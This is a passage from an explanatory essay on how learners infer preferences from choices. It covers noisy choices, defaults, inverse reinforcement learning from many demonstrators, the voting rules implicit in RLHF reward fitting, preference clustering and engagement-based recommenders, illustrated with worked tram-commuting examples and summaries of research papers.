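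*Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis* (2019) studied laboratory games in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. Its test, which doesn't assume a particular error distribution, rejected quantal response for the players as a group, but for fewer than half of them individually. Perhaps the players made different kinds of errors, so no single error model fit them all. But each player also provides much less data than the group, which makes a rejection less likely.

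### When a larger group helps

It's tempting to hope that mistakes cancel out in a large enough group. Whether they do depends on whether people make them independently.

Suppose a new tram line saves everyone 10 minutes. Each commuter's estimate of the saving is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. If the errors are independent, the average of n estimates has a standard deviation of 20/√n. Now suppose a popular travel app also leads everyone to underestimate the saving by 6 minutes. The typical error of the average is then

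√(6² + 20²/n)

| Number of commuters | Typical error, independent errors only | Typical error with the shared bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 minutes | 20.9 minutes |
| 100 | 2 minutes | 6.3 minutes |
| 10,000 | 0.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |

With 10,000 commuters, the random errors almost cancel out but the shared bias does not shrink, so the extra data mostly narrow the learner's uncertainty around the wrong answer.

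Even independent errors don't cancel completely when people choose between options. Suppose 70 percent of residents prefer the tram, and everyone picks the wrong option 20 percent of the time. The tram's share is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

The majority is right, but the tram looks less popular than it is because more people can mistakenly choose against it than mistakenly choose it. If the learner knows the error rate, it can calculate the tram's true support as (0.62 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.7.

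A bias in one direction can reverse the result. If 70 percent of a city's residents would prefer the tram, but 40 percent of that group don't know it exists, and nobody makes any other mistake, the tram's share is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 and the majority drives. The shares would be the same in a larger city.

### Treating variation as differences in taste

A learner can also avoid the question of mistakes by treating all variation in choices as variation in preferences, which is called random utility. This approach assumes that each choice is the best one under some utility function, and that these functions have a stable distribution in the population. The learner then tries to infer the distribution.

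*Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models* (Kitamura and Stoye, 2016) develops a test for this model that puts almost no restrictions on how people differ. The simplest case is like the two weeks when Dora and Emil each spent 10 euros on tram rides and parking. In week 1, a ride cost 2 euros and an hour of parking cost 1 euro, and in week 2 the prices were swapped. Suppose many other people had the same budgets.

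Anyone who bought more than 3⅓ rides in week 1 chose a basket that would have cost less in week 2, and anyone who bought more than 3⅓ hours of parking in week 2 chose one that would have cost less in week 1. A consistent person can't do both, because each choice would reveal a preference for that week's basket over the other. So if everyone is consistent, the shares of people making each choice can't add up to more than 100 percent. If 60 percent bought that many rides in week 1 and 55 percent bought that much parking in week 2, no distribution of consistent preferences fits the data, even if different people answered the survey each week.

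Dora bought 5 rides in week 1, and Emil bought 5 hours in week 2. Neither did both, so the shares are 50 percent each and the pair just passes. No single consistent buyer could have produced their totals, but the totals fit a model in which people can differ.

With more budgets, the test divides each one into segments according to which other budgets could have covered the same purchases. It lists every combination of segments that a consistent person's purchases could fall in, then checks whether some mix of these combinations reproduces the observed shares. For three types of goods over eight years, the list can exceed 100,000 combinations. Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British household spending. The estimated shares usually violated the model, but never by a statistically significant amount. In one case, two shares added up to 1.006, when the model allows at most 1.

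Passing this test is reasonable evidence that a mix of consistent people could have produced the data. But many different mixes usually fit the same shares, and passing doesn't show that the variation comes from taste. If everyone prefers the tram but a random 40 percent misread the timetable each morning and drive, the city's daily totals are the same as if 40 percent preferred driving. To tell these cases apart, the learner needs something that affects people's mistakes without affecting what they want.

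### What a default can reveal

Defaults sometimes have this effect. Many employers enroll new staff in a pension plan unless they opt out, while others enroll only those who sign up. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) shows how to use this difference.

Suppose 80 percent of an employer's staff enroll when enrollment is the default and 40 percent enroll when it isn't. The learner sees each person under only one default and makes four assumptions:

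1. The default doesn't change which option anyone prefers.
2. The people who face each default are alike on average, for example because the employer assigned it at random.
3. Anyone who would make the same choice under both defaults prefers what they choose.
4. Nobody does the opposite of the default just because it is the default.

The 40 percent of staff who sign up without a default would also stay enrolled under automatic enrollment, and the 20 percent who opt out of automatic enrollment wouldn't sign up without a default either. The remaining 40 percent follow the default, so their choices don't show what they prefer. Between 40 and 80 percent of the staff therefore prefer to enroll, depending on how many in this last group do.

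The range depends on the fourth assumption. Without it, some people might enroll only when the employer doesn't push them to, and the share who prefer to enroll could be anywhere from 20 to 100 percent.

To get a single number, the learner could assume that people who follow the default have the same preferences, on average, as people who ignore it. Of the 60 percent who ignore it, two thirds enroll, so the estimate for everyone is 67 percent. But people who follow the default may have less reason to care. If half the staff are temporary, for example, the learner can make the assumption separately for each group:

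| Staff | Enroll by default | Enroll by signing up | Estimated share who prefer to enroll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 90% | 60% | 60 / (60 + 10) ≈ 86% |
| Temporary | 70% | 20% | 20 / (20 + 30) = 40% |

The average is now 63 percent. The earlier figure was too high because permanent staff are more likely both to ignore the default and to want a pension.

The employer could also make it easier to choose. Suppose a one-page form raises enrollment from 40 to 60 percent when people have to sign up, and lowers it from 80 to 75 percent when they have to opt out. If the form doesn't change what anyone wants, the possible share of people who want to enroll narrows from 40–80 percent to 60–75 percent, without any assumption about the people who still follow the default.

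Goldin and Reck applied the method to a large American health care and insurance firm, where 49 percent of new employees joined the pension plan when they had to sign up and 86 percent did when they were enrolled by default. About 63 percent ignored the default, and 78 percent of these preferred to enroll. After adjusting for pay, age, sex and race, the estimated share of all employees who preferred to enroll was 75 percent. In a model where people are more likely to follow the default when they have less at stake, it was 69 percent. Both estimates suggest that a clear majority wanted the pension, while the unadjusted range of 49 to 86 percent starts just below half.

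The method can't detect a mistake that people make under both defaults. Someone who never enrolls because they can't resist spending the money today may badly regret it at 70, but the learner will infer that they don't want a pension. The third assumption is therefore one of Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. It is much weaker than assuming that everyone always chooses what they prefer, but enrollment data can't confirm it.

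### When a choice isn't a preference

Choices can mislead a learner even when nobody makes a mistake. In his 1977 essay *Rational Fools*, Amartya Sen argued that people sometimes act from commitment, by which he meant knowingly choosing something that leaves them worse off than an alternative would. Suppose Yusuf takes a slow, crowded tram because he thinks it's wrong to drive into the city. He would be more comfortable in his car, and he doesn't expect to notice any difference in air quality. A learner that treats his choice as a sign of what is good for him will wrongly infer that he is better off taking the tram.

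Acting on principle differs from altruism, or concern for other people's rewards. A learner can sometimes estimate altruism by observing the same person in different groups. Yusuf might take the tram on principle even if he thought his decision made no difference to anyone. We could still predict his travel perfectly with a reward function that gives him points for following his principles, but a higher reward then wouldn't mean that he was better off.

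Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues went further in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), arguing that preferences don't capture the values and reasons behind them, and that some values may not fit on a single scale. They propose that AI systems follow standards that suit their role and that the people affected could agree on. For example, a transport office's system might follow the standard that wheelchair users should be able to reach every stop, even if travel records show few wheelchair users because most stops have steps.

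Some economists would answer Sen by defining preference as just a summary of choice. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a similar view in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. By this definition, Yusuf prefers the tram because he chooses it, and his reasons are irrelevant. That seems fine for predicting ridership, but the mayor can't use it to learn whether a faster tram would help Yusuf more than a cheaper parking space. A more practical reason to rely on choices is that people live with the consequences. Someone who pays three euros to save fifteen minutes has given better evidence of what those minutes are worth than someone who just names a price.

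People can also give inconsistent answers when asked directly for their judgments. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two datasets of the kind developers use to train AI systems on human judgments, in which annotators rated AI responses or the harmfulness of requests. One annotator rated the same exchange of hellos between a user and an AI three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another gave a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum harm rating in one wording and zero in another. When annotators rated pairs of harmful requests that meant the same thing, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points about 17 percent of the time.

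Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that some answers don't reflect any preference, and that people construct other answers on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. They accept that someone who chooses A over B in 75 percent of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A, as random utility theory suggests. But they object to treating every inconsistency this way, because some people have no preference and others are reacting to the wording.

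The errors also don't seem to cancel out. In the harm dataset, the less consistent half of annotators gave ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. But this doesn't show that the consistent annotators were right. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves, which could explain part of the difference.

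Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions and rewording others to find out which answers are stable. This would identify the annotator who couldn't decide how to rate a greeting, but not annotators who consistently understand "helpful" in different ways, with one looking for information and another for comfort. Consistency is also weak evidence of what commuters prefer, since someone who drives purely out of habit is as consistent as someone who loves driving.

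## Learning one reward function from many people

Even if the learner could correct every mistake, it would still have to recommend one transport plan based on records from thousands of commuters. It could pool the records and fit one reward function to everybody, sort people into types and fit one to each, or try to estimate how rewards vary across the whole population. The last option requires the most informative data.

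### People who almost agree

Pooling makes most sense if people want roughly the same thing. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes and euros. Each person's weights are those of a common reward plus random noise, and everyone does what is best under their own weights.

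Suppose the tram takes 30 minutes and costs 2 euros, while driving takes 20 minutes and costs 5. Under the common reward, a minute is worth 0.25 euros, so including time, the tram costs 9.50 euros and driving costs 10. But the value people put on a minute varies, with a standard deviation of 0.10 euros. About 31 percent of commuters value a minute at more than 0.30 euros, so they drive.

Several standard IRL methods use feature matching, in which they look for behavior with the same average features as the observed behavior. Here the averages are 26.9 minutes and 2.93 euros. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, any behavior with these averages is worth as much as the observed behavior, whatever the weights are. The learner therefore does as well as someone who copies a randomly chosen commuter every morning. Under the common reward, that costs about 9.65 euros a trip, 15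 cents more than always taking the tram.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, if the noise follows a normal distribution, the expected loss is at most proportional to the number of features times the standard deviation of the noise. In some cases the loss does grow with the number of features. Observing more people doesn't remove the loss, because the average still includes everyone whose noise led them to the worse option.

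In this example, the learner could do better by recommending whatever most people choose. That doesn't always work. Suppose people give speed and comfort a weight of about 1 each, with a standard deviation of 0.30:

| Option | Speed | Comfort | Value under the common reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Car | 1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Bus | −0.1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Someone drives if their weight on speed is more than 1.2 times their weight on comfort, takes the bus if their weight on comfort is more than 1.2 times their weight on speed, and otherwise takes the tram. About a third of people choose each option, although the tram is best under the common reward.

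Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more features and rotate the options' roles, so that on these features the car is the balanced choice. If the common reward depended only on the new features, people would again split evenly, but the car would be best. The two common rewards produce the same behavior, so the learner can't tell them apart even if it watches infinitely many people and knows exactly what each of them does. No algorithm can therefore beat copying a random person in the worst case. In the table, copying a random person loses only about 0.07, because the noise is modest.

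The researchers defend their assumption with an analogy from John Rawls, who compared people's moral judgments to the speech of people who share a grammar but make slips. The analogy seems more plausible for judgments about cruelty than for preferences about commuting. If half a city loves driving and half hates it, a learner that treats differences in taste as noise will infer a common reward that is indifferent to driving. In effect, it averages their rewards with equal weights.

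### Shared goals and partial knowledge

Feature matching copies people's mistakes. Suppose two colleagues both want the fastest route to work. The route has two legs, each with a main road and a shortcut. One colleague knows only the shortcut on the first leg, and the other knows only the one on the second. On each leg, one colleague takes the shortcut and the other takes the main road, so a method that matches averages will assign the same reward to both roads.

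The method of Kim et al., which intersects the sets of rewards that fit each imperfect demonstrator, can avoid this. Suppose the learner knows that each colleague's route is at most five minutes slower than the best one. Then neither shortcut can save more than five minutes, because the colleague who misses it would otherwise exceed that limit. But the limits also allow each shortcut to lose five minutes. To choose, the method picks the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline known to be worse. If the baseline is a newcomer who stays on the main roads, the method concludes that each shortcut saves five minutes. It can then recommend taking both, which neither colleague does.

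Kim and colleagues prove that the method can recover the right rewards even if nobody in the data is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. A new demonstrator is most useful if they do things that nobody else did and have a tight limit.

The researchers tested this on simulated 20-by-20 grids with 20 shortcuts, using demonstrators who each knew only one shortcut. They scored the truly best behavior under the learned reward and measured how far it fell below the maximum possible score. The average shortfall was 0.389 with one demonstrator and 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that pooled everyone's data, the shortfall barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. They found a similar pattern when a small language model learned to judge solutions to arithmetic problems from five demonstrators, each of whom could use only one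 of five tools. With all five demonstrators, the model preferred the correct solution to a nearly correct one 75 percent of the time. With the pooled method, it did so 32 percent of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

The stated limits have to be right, though. If a shortcut saves eight minutes, a limit of five minutes excludes the true value. The researchers suggest starting with loose limits when nobody knows the right ones, then tightening them gradually while checking the results on other data. The method also assumes that everyone shares a goal, so it would mistake someone who dislikes a shortcut for someone who hasn't found it.

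### The voting rule inside the fit

Sometimes the learner has comparisons instead of trips. A city might show residents two transport plans at a time and ask which they prefer. Developers of AI chatbots do the same with pairs of responses, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The usual next step is to fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each option a score u and assumes that

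probability of choosing A over B = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B))

The learner picks the scores that make the observed answers most likely. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when the answers come from people with different preferences, these scores rank the options by Borda count, or average win rate.

Suppose 60 percent of residents rank plan A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A.

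| Comparison | Residents who prefer the first plan | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A beats both B and C by a majority. But its Borda score is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6, while B's is (0.4 + 1) / 2 = 0.7 and C's is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2. The learner therefore ranks B first.

The table also shows why the theorem holds. The model mispredicts every comparison but gets each plan's average win rate right. For A, the predictions of 42 and 78 percent average 60 percent, which matches A's actual average. Predicted and actual averages always match at the best fit, and an option with a higher score has a higher predicted win rate, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by average wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this property of the averages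 back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

B is a defensible winner because it is nobody's last choice. Borda count generally favors options that most people find acceptable, which a council might want. But nobody chose the rule, and decisions that seem technical can change it. For example, some developers replace people's answers for each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this produces Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many contests they win. A then comes first, with two wins to B's one. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions in general as implicit aggregation rules.

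The choice of comparisons also matters, because under Borda count C can affect how A and B rank, which violates one of Arrow's requirements. If the city draws plans at random for each comparison, and draws A and B equally often, A wins whenever C makes up less than a fifth of the draws. Adding several nearly identical versions of C could then make B win again. Ariel Procaccia and colleagues proposed giving less weight to options that have many close neighbors, but someone has to decide which plans count as close.

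Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, found the same sensitivity in a survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else, treating the four answers as options. With equal sampling, Borda count ranked the third answer first, although no group liked it best. With modestly different sampling, it ranked a different answer first. The average reward across all respondents was highest for "not at all likely", regardless of the sampling.

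People who understand the rule can also exploit it. If the 60 percent claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

A learner can sometimes detect that no single set of scores fits the comparisons. Under the standard model, if A is equally likely to beat B and C, then B and C should be tied. Here, A beats each of them 60 percent of the time, yet everyone prefers B to C. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) gives an exact condition under which a single set of scores can represent the comparisons. Comparisons can meet this condition even when people disagree. If every pair splits evenly, equal scores fit perfectly, whether the residents are indifferent or have strong, opposing preferences.

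The Borda theorem also assumes that each option gets its own score. Most real systems calculate scores from features, which can cause worse failures. Suppose the learner scores trips only by how long they take. Everyone prefers a direct 30-minute trip to a 29-minute trip with a change, and everyone prefers a 15-minute trip to both. The learner has to favor shorter trips to fit most of these preferences, so it ranks the 29-minute trip above the 30-minute one, which nobody wants. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that many ways of fitting a weighted sum of features can produce a ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.

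### The same comparisons, opposite totals

The learner might try to add up utilities instead of counting wins. But the 60/40 comparisons don't determine which plan has the higher total, even if everyone's utilities run from 0 to 10:

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **If the majority nearly ties A and B** | | | |
| Utility for the 60 percent | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40 percent | 0 | 10 | 5 |
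| Average | 6 | 9.4 | 2 |
| **If the majority barely likes B** | | | |
| Utility for the 60 percent | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40 percent | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4.6 | 2 |

Each group ranks the plans the same way in both cases, so every comparison has the same result. Only the majority's utility for B changes, from 9 to 1, and this changes which plan has the higher total.

When people choose noisily, how often each person picks an option carries some information about how strongly they prefer it, but pooling anonymous answers mixes this information across people. Halpern and colleagues explain that, under the Bradley–Terry model, two populations can show the same overall split between just two options and still have different average utilities. Suppose a third of residents prefer the tram to the bus by 4 units, and the rest prefer the bus by about 1.05. The model predicts an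 even split, as it would if everyone were indifferent, but average utility is about 0.6 units higher with the tram.

The survey also describes how much a learner can lose by working from comparisons. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a number η measures how reliably people choose the option they prefer. In the worst case, when η is large, the best option has at least roughly η times the total utility of the Borda winner. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a ratio much below η/2. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more reliably, because someone who always picks the option they prefer never shows whether the choice was close.

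### Sorting people into types

If the learner could separate the 60 percent from the 40 percent, it could at least avoid fitting one reward to both. Monica Babeş-Vroman and colleagues proposed such a method for IRL in 2011. It starts by guessing a reward for each type and then repeats two steps:

1. For each record, work out how likely each type would be to behave that way, and from this the probability that the record belongs to each type.
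2. Refit each type's reward, giving more weight to the records that probably belong to it.

Suppose one type of person takes the tram on 90 percent of days, another takes it on 20 percent, and the types are equally common. If the learner sees someone take the tram once, the probability that they belong to the first type is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2), or 82 percent. If it sees them take the tram on four days out of five, the probability is 98 percent. The learner can therefore sort people into types much better when it can follow the same person over time.

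The method requires the number of types in advance. In 2012, Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim inferred it from the data instead. Noothigattu and colleagues describe both papers as being about a single agent with several intentions, so the clusters needn't be groups of people. Someone who drives on shopping days and takes the tram on other days might have records in two clusters.

Later methods assume that people share some of what they value. In 2025, *Learning From Diverse Experts* proposed inferring a reward with several components from each expert and penalizing differences between the experts' components. The experts can then weigh speed and safety differently, but should agree on which trips are fast and which are safe. A separate network estimates the weights behind each demonstration when nobody has recorded them. The method came close to the experts' own performance when every demonstration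 was labeled with its weights, and it was competitive with other methods when labels were scarce or noisy.

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a whole society. Its model has three parts: a shared account of how well each action serves each value, a set of groups that weigh the values differently, and an assignment of every person to a group. The algorithm learns from people's answers to two kinds of question. Answers to "Which of these trips is safer?" help it learn what safety means, and answers to "Which do you prefer?" help it learn how much safety matters to the person answering. It searches for groups whose weights predict their members' preferences well and differ clearly from those of other groups.

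The researchers tested the method on simulated people. Fifteen firefighters had five ways of balancing professionalism against saving lives at all costs. The method usually found four groups, which together predicted 97 percent of the firefighters' preferences in comparisons it hadn't trained on. In a driving task, 28 agents had 14 ways of weighing speed of arrival, safety and comfort. The method found between four and six groups and predicted 91 percent of preferences. The predictions were good, but the method merged most of the 14 value systems into larger groups.

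A city that reports four types of resident could overlook a small minority in the same way. Someone who needs step-free stops might end up in a group that mostly cares about speed, and a high average score wouldn't reveal the problem. The method also depends on people agreeing about what each value means. If cyclists and drivers disagree about which street is safe, a 0.6 weight on safety means something different for each group.

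### What an even split can mean

Instead of choosing a number of types, the learner could try to recover the whole distribution of preferences, but anonymous comparisons often don't contain enough information for this. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) work out the feasible set of population shares, meaning the proportions of people with each first choice that could have produced the observed comparisons.

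In one city, half the residents rank tram over bus over car, and half rank car over bus over tram. In another, half rank bus over tram over car, and half rank car over tram over bus. Residents of both cities split evenly on every pair of options, but half the residents of the first city rank the tram first, and nobody in the second does. From these pairwise comparisons alone, the tram's share of first choices could be anything from 0 to 50 percent.

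Even for a single pair, an even split can have several causes. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that anonymous answers identify the balance of opinion but not whether the disagreement is lasting, random, or a product of making people choose. Extra questions can distinguish three extreme cases:

| Why residents split evenly between tram and bus | People who change their answer when asked again | People who say "no preference" if they can |
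|---|---|---|
| Half always want the tram and half always want the bus | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone's preference varies randomly from day to day | 50% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference, so they guess | 50% | 100% |

Real populations usually mix these. Repeated questions show how much of the disagreement is lasting, because

disagreement between two people − disagreement between one person's two answers = τ / 2

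τ is the variance in people's average answers, counting tram as 1 and bus as −1. Suppose 60 percent of answers favor the tram. Two randomly chosen people then disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 percent of the time. If people contradict themselves 20 percent of the time, τ is 2 × (0.48 − 0.20) = 0.56. If nobody ever changed their answer, τ would be 0.96, so a little over half of the variation in answers comes from lasting differences between people.

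This calculation assumes that people answer independently each time. If they stick to their first answer to seem consistent, as Dvorak and Fischbacher worried, disagreement will look more lasting than it is. Saravanan and colleagues add that lasting disagreement doesn't always reflect different values. Someone with the wrong timetable will also give the same answer every time.

A "no preference" answer is ambiguous as well. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes people who are indifferent from people who feel conflicted. A commuter might not care whether the city builds a tram or a road, or might be torn between clean air and a short trip because both matter a lot to them. A forced choice hides both states, and a "no preference" option records them as the same answer.

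Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of possible scores for each option instead of a single number. They tested this method on comparisons of chatbot responses, some of which people had judged for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The scoring model wasn't told which goal each comparison was judged on, but its scores for a response spread out when the two goals conflicted. When prompts were designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, marking down responses with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to prefer harmful answers. The spread is a useful sign that something is missing from the data, but it doesn't show how many people hold each view.

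### Asking about three options

Pairwise answers also don't show whether people who like one option tend to like another. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* for a model in which utilities follow a normal distribution across the population. In the simplest case, all options have the same average utility, so people split evenly on every pair, however the utilities are related.

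Suppose a city could run a tram, a red bus and a blue bus, and people would split evenly between any two of them. If people's feelings about the three are unrelated, a third of them will choose each when all three are available. If the buses differ only in color, half will take the tram and a quarter will take each bus. The standard model predicts equal thirds in both cases because it assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In the second case, a learner using this model would overestimate how many people would leave the tram if the city added the blue bus.

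Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that asking people for the best of three options solves the problem. Suppose 40 percent pick the tram and 30 percent pick each bus. If utilities vary equally for all three options, and liking the tram is unrelated to liking the buses, the correlation between people's utilities for the two buses must be about 0.62. With more options, the learner can combine answers about different sets of three to recover all the averages and correlations, up to the choice of zero and scale. The method also improved predictions of individual preferences on several real datasets.

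Choices among three options can also help identify hidden types. An and Du describe work by Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues, who showed that pairwise answers can be insufficient for this and used three-way comparisons to sort people into types. According to Halpern and colleagues, two pairwise answers from the same person can be enough under some conditions. With the distribution of types, the learner can calculate the result under many welfare functions, not only Borda count. Shirali and colleagues found that pairing each comparison with another by the same person also helps when the aim is only to get closer to the average reward.

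But more detailed answers don't always lead to an efficient method. Shirali and colleagues also considered a learner that receives every type's answer about every pair but doesn't estimate a separate reward for each type. With enough data, their method finds the best policy for the average reward, but it uses only the pairs on which all types agree. They proved that no method of this kind can use the other pairs and still be guaranteed to find that policy. To learn efficiently from disagreements, the learner has to estimate each type's reward separately.

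A transport office already has some of the data it needs. Travel cards record each person's repeated choices, and when a line closes, the records show what its riders choose instead. But travel records contain no equivalent of "no preference", because a commuter who has no preference between the tram and the bus still has to take one of them.

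## Reading values from platform usage

People who open a social media app see only what the platform has picked for them, whereas a commuter with no preference between the tram and the bus can see both. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, users of Twitter (now X) write about 400 million posts a day, and each reads only a few hundred.

Usage data therefore come from a loop:

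1. The platform gathers posts that a user might like and removes illegal ones.
2. It ranks them, mostly by how likely the user is to react.
3. The user looks at the posts near the top and clicks, likes, replies or scrolls past.
4. The platform uses these reactions to decide what to show next.

A post that the platform didn't show can't get a reaction, so a learner that counts reactions is partly measuring the platform's own decisions.

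### Correcting for exposure

Suppose the transport office has an app that shows one short video about a transport plan on each visit. Interested residents click for details.

| Video | Views | Clicks | Clicks per 100 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram extension | 10,000 | 300 | 3 |
| Bike lanes | 1,000 | 80 | 8 |

The tram video has almost four times as many clicks, but residents who saw the bike video were more than twice as likely to click. The click rates differ by 5 percentage points, and with this many views, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 2.

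Another way to make the same correction is to divide each video's clicks by its chance of appearing. The app showed the tram video on 10 of every 11 visits, which gives 300 ÷ (10/11) = 330. It showed the bike video on 1 of every 11, which gives 80 ÷ (1/11) = 880. These are estimates of how many clicks each video would have received if the app had shown it on all 11,000 visits. This method also works when the chances change from one visit to the next, because the learner can weight each click separately.

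Without a correction, the error can last forever. Suppose the app gives 10 of every 11 views to whichever video has more clicks so far. The next 11,000 visits will again produce roughly 300 clicks for the tram and 80 for bike lanes, as will the 11,000 after that. This can happen without users copying each other, unlike in the music markets, where listeners could see what others had downloaded.

### What the correction can't fix

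Dividing by views assumes that similar people saw each video, but platforms choose who sees what. Suppose the app showed the bike video only to cyclists, who make up a tenth of residents, and other residents would click on it 1 percent of the time. The rate for the whole city would be 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.7 percent, which puts the tram ahead again. The learner can't calculate this from the app's records, because non-cyclists had no chance of seeing the bike video. The office could solve this by showing a randomly chosen video on a small share of visits.

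Showing random videos doesn't help if the feed changes what people want. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. Switching to the algorithmic feed made people engage more and moved their political opinions to the right, for example on the war in Ukraine. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. A learner would therefore infer different opinions from data collected before and after people switched to the algorithmic feed, and turning the algorithm off wouldn't restore the earlier ones.

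Carroll, Dragan and colleagues point out in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that anyone who chooses a recommendation system also chooses how it will change its users. A system trained to do well over a long period has an incentive to make people easier to satisfy. They recommend estimating these changes before releasing a system.

If the learner gives every click equal weight, residents who use the app more can have more influence. A resident who opens the app ten times a day has 70 times as many chances to click as one who opens it once a week. The learner could instead give every resident equal weight, but that would require choosing an aggregation rule.

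### Impulse and considered preference

A click may not show what a person values, even if that person is a typical resident who saw every option. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest may have hoped that someone would take it away.

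In their model, each user has an impulsive side and a considered side. After each item, the impulsive side goes straight on to the next with probability p, and the considered side gets no say. The considered side still wants another item with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, each item is worth v on average. Every item also takes time that the user could have spent on something worth W. This gives

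expected items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wants, and the second covers the items they consume afterward on impulse. The model assumes that people can foresee the net value of a visit, so they stay away if it would be negative.

Suppose v is 2 and W is 1, and a platform tests two changes to its content:

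| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| People want more of it | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| People find it harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

Both changes lengthen visits from 5 items to 9, but one makes users much better off and the other makes them much worse off. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't distinguish the two changes, even if its only goal is to make users happy.

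If the platform keeps making the content harder to put down, visits reach 10 items when p is 5/6, and the net value is zero. If p increases any further, users quit altogether. Engagement would rise steadily and then collapse, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey".

They prove that if the content that keeps people longest is different from the content that is best for them, then the engaging content is more "moreish" (it has a higher p), or people want it for longer but get less from each item, or both. The second can happen without any impulse. Suppose someone needs to fix a bicycle. With short, clear videos, v is 3 and q is 0.5, so they watch 2 on average and gain 4. With a padded series, v is 1.5 and q is 0.8, so they watch 5 on average and gain only 2.5.

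Engagement is a good guide when little of the content is moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. For example, suppose p is never above 0.1, v stays within 0.05 of 2, and visits to the best content last 10 items. According to the theorem, if the platform maximizes engagement, each user loses at most about 1.2 in value per visit, compared with a best possible value of about 10.

A platform can ask people after a visit how worthwhile it was. If longer visits get worse ratings, the content is probably moreish, meaning hard to stop consuming. The platform can also ask how long they had meant to stay. When the content was harder to stop consuming, users wanted 5 items and consumed 9. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to decide how far to trust engagement, not to replace it.

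The model treats the considered side's preferences as the person's real ones, which is another normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The assumption seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less obviously right for someone who thinks they ought to read more about tax policy and would rather watch football.

### What Twitter's feed selected

Two audits compared what X's users react to with what they say they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 American users in February 2023, when the platform was still called Twitter. A browser extension collected the first 10 tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the 10 latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets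 and asked each person questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. In an earlier version of the paper, 62 percent of the algorithm's political tweets expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the chronological set, and 46 percent expressed hostility toward a political opponent, compared with 38 percent. People felt worse about the other political side after reading the algorithm's selection.

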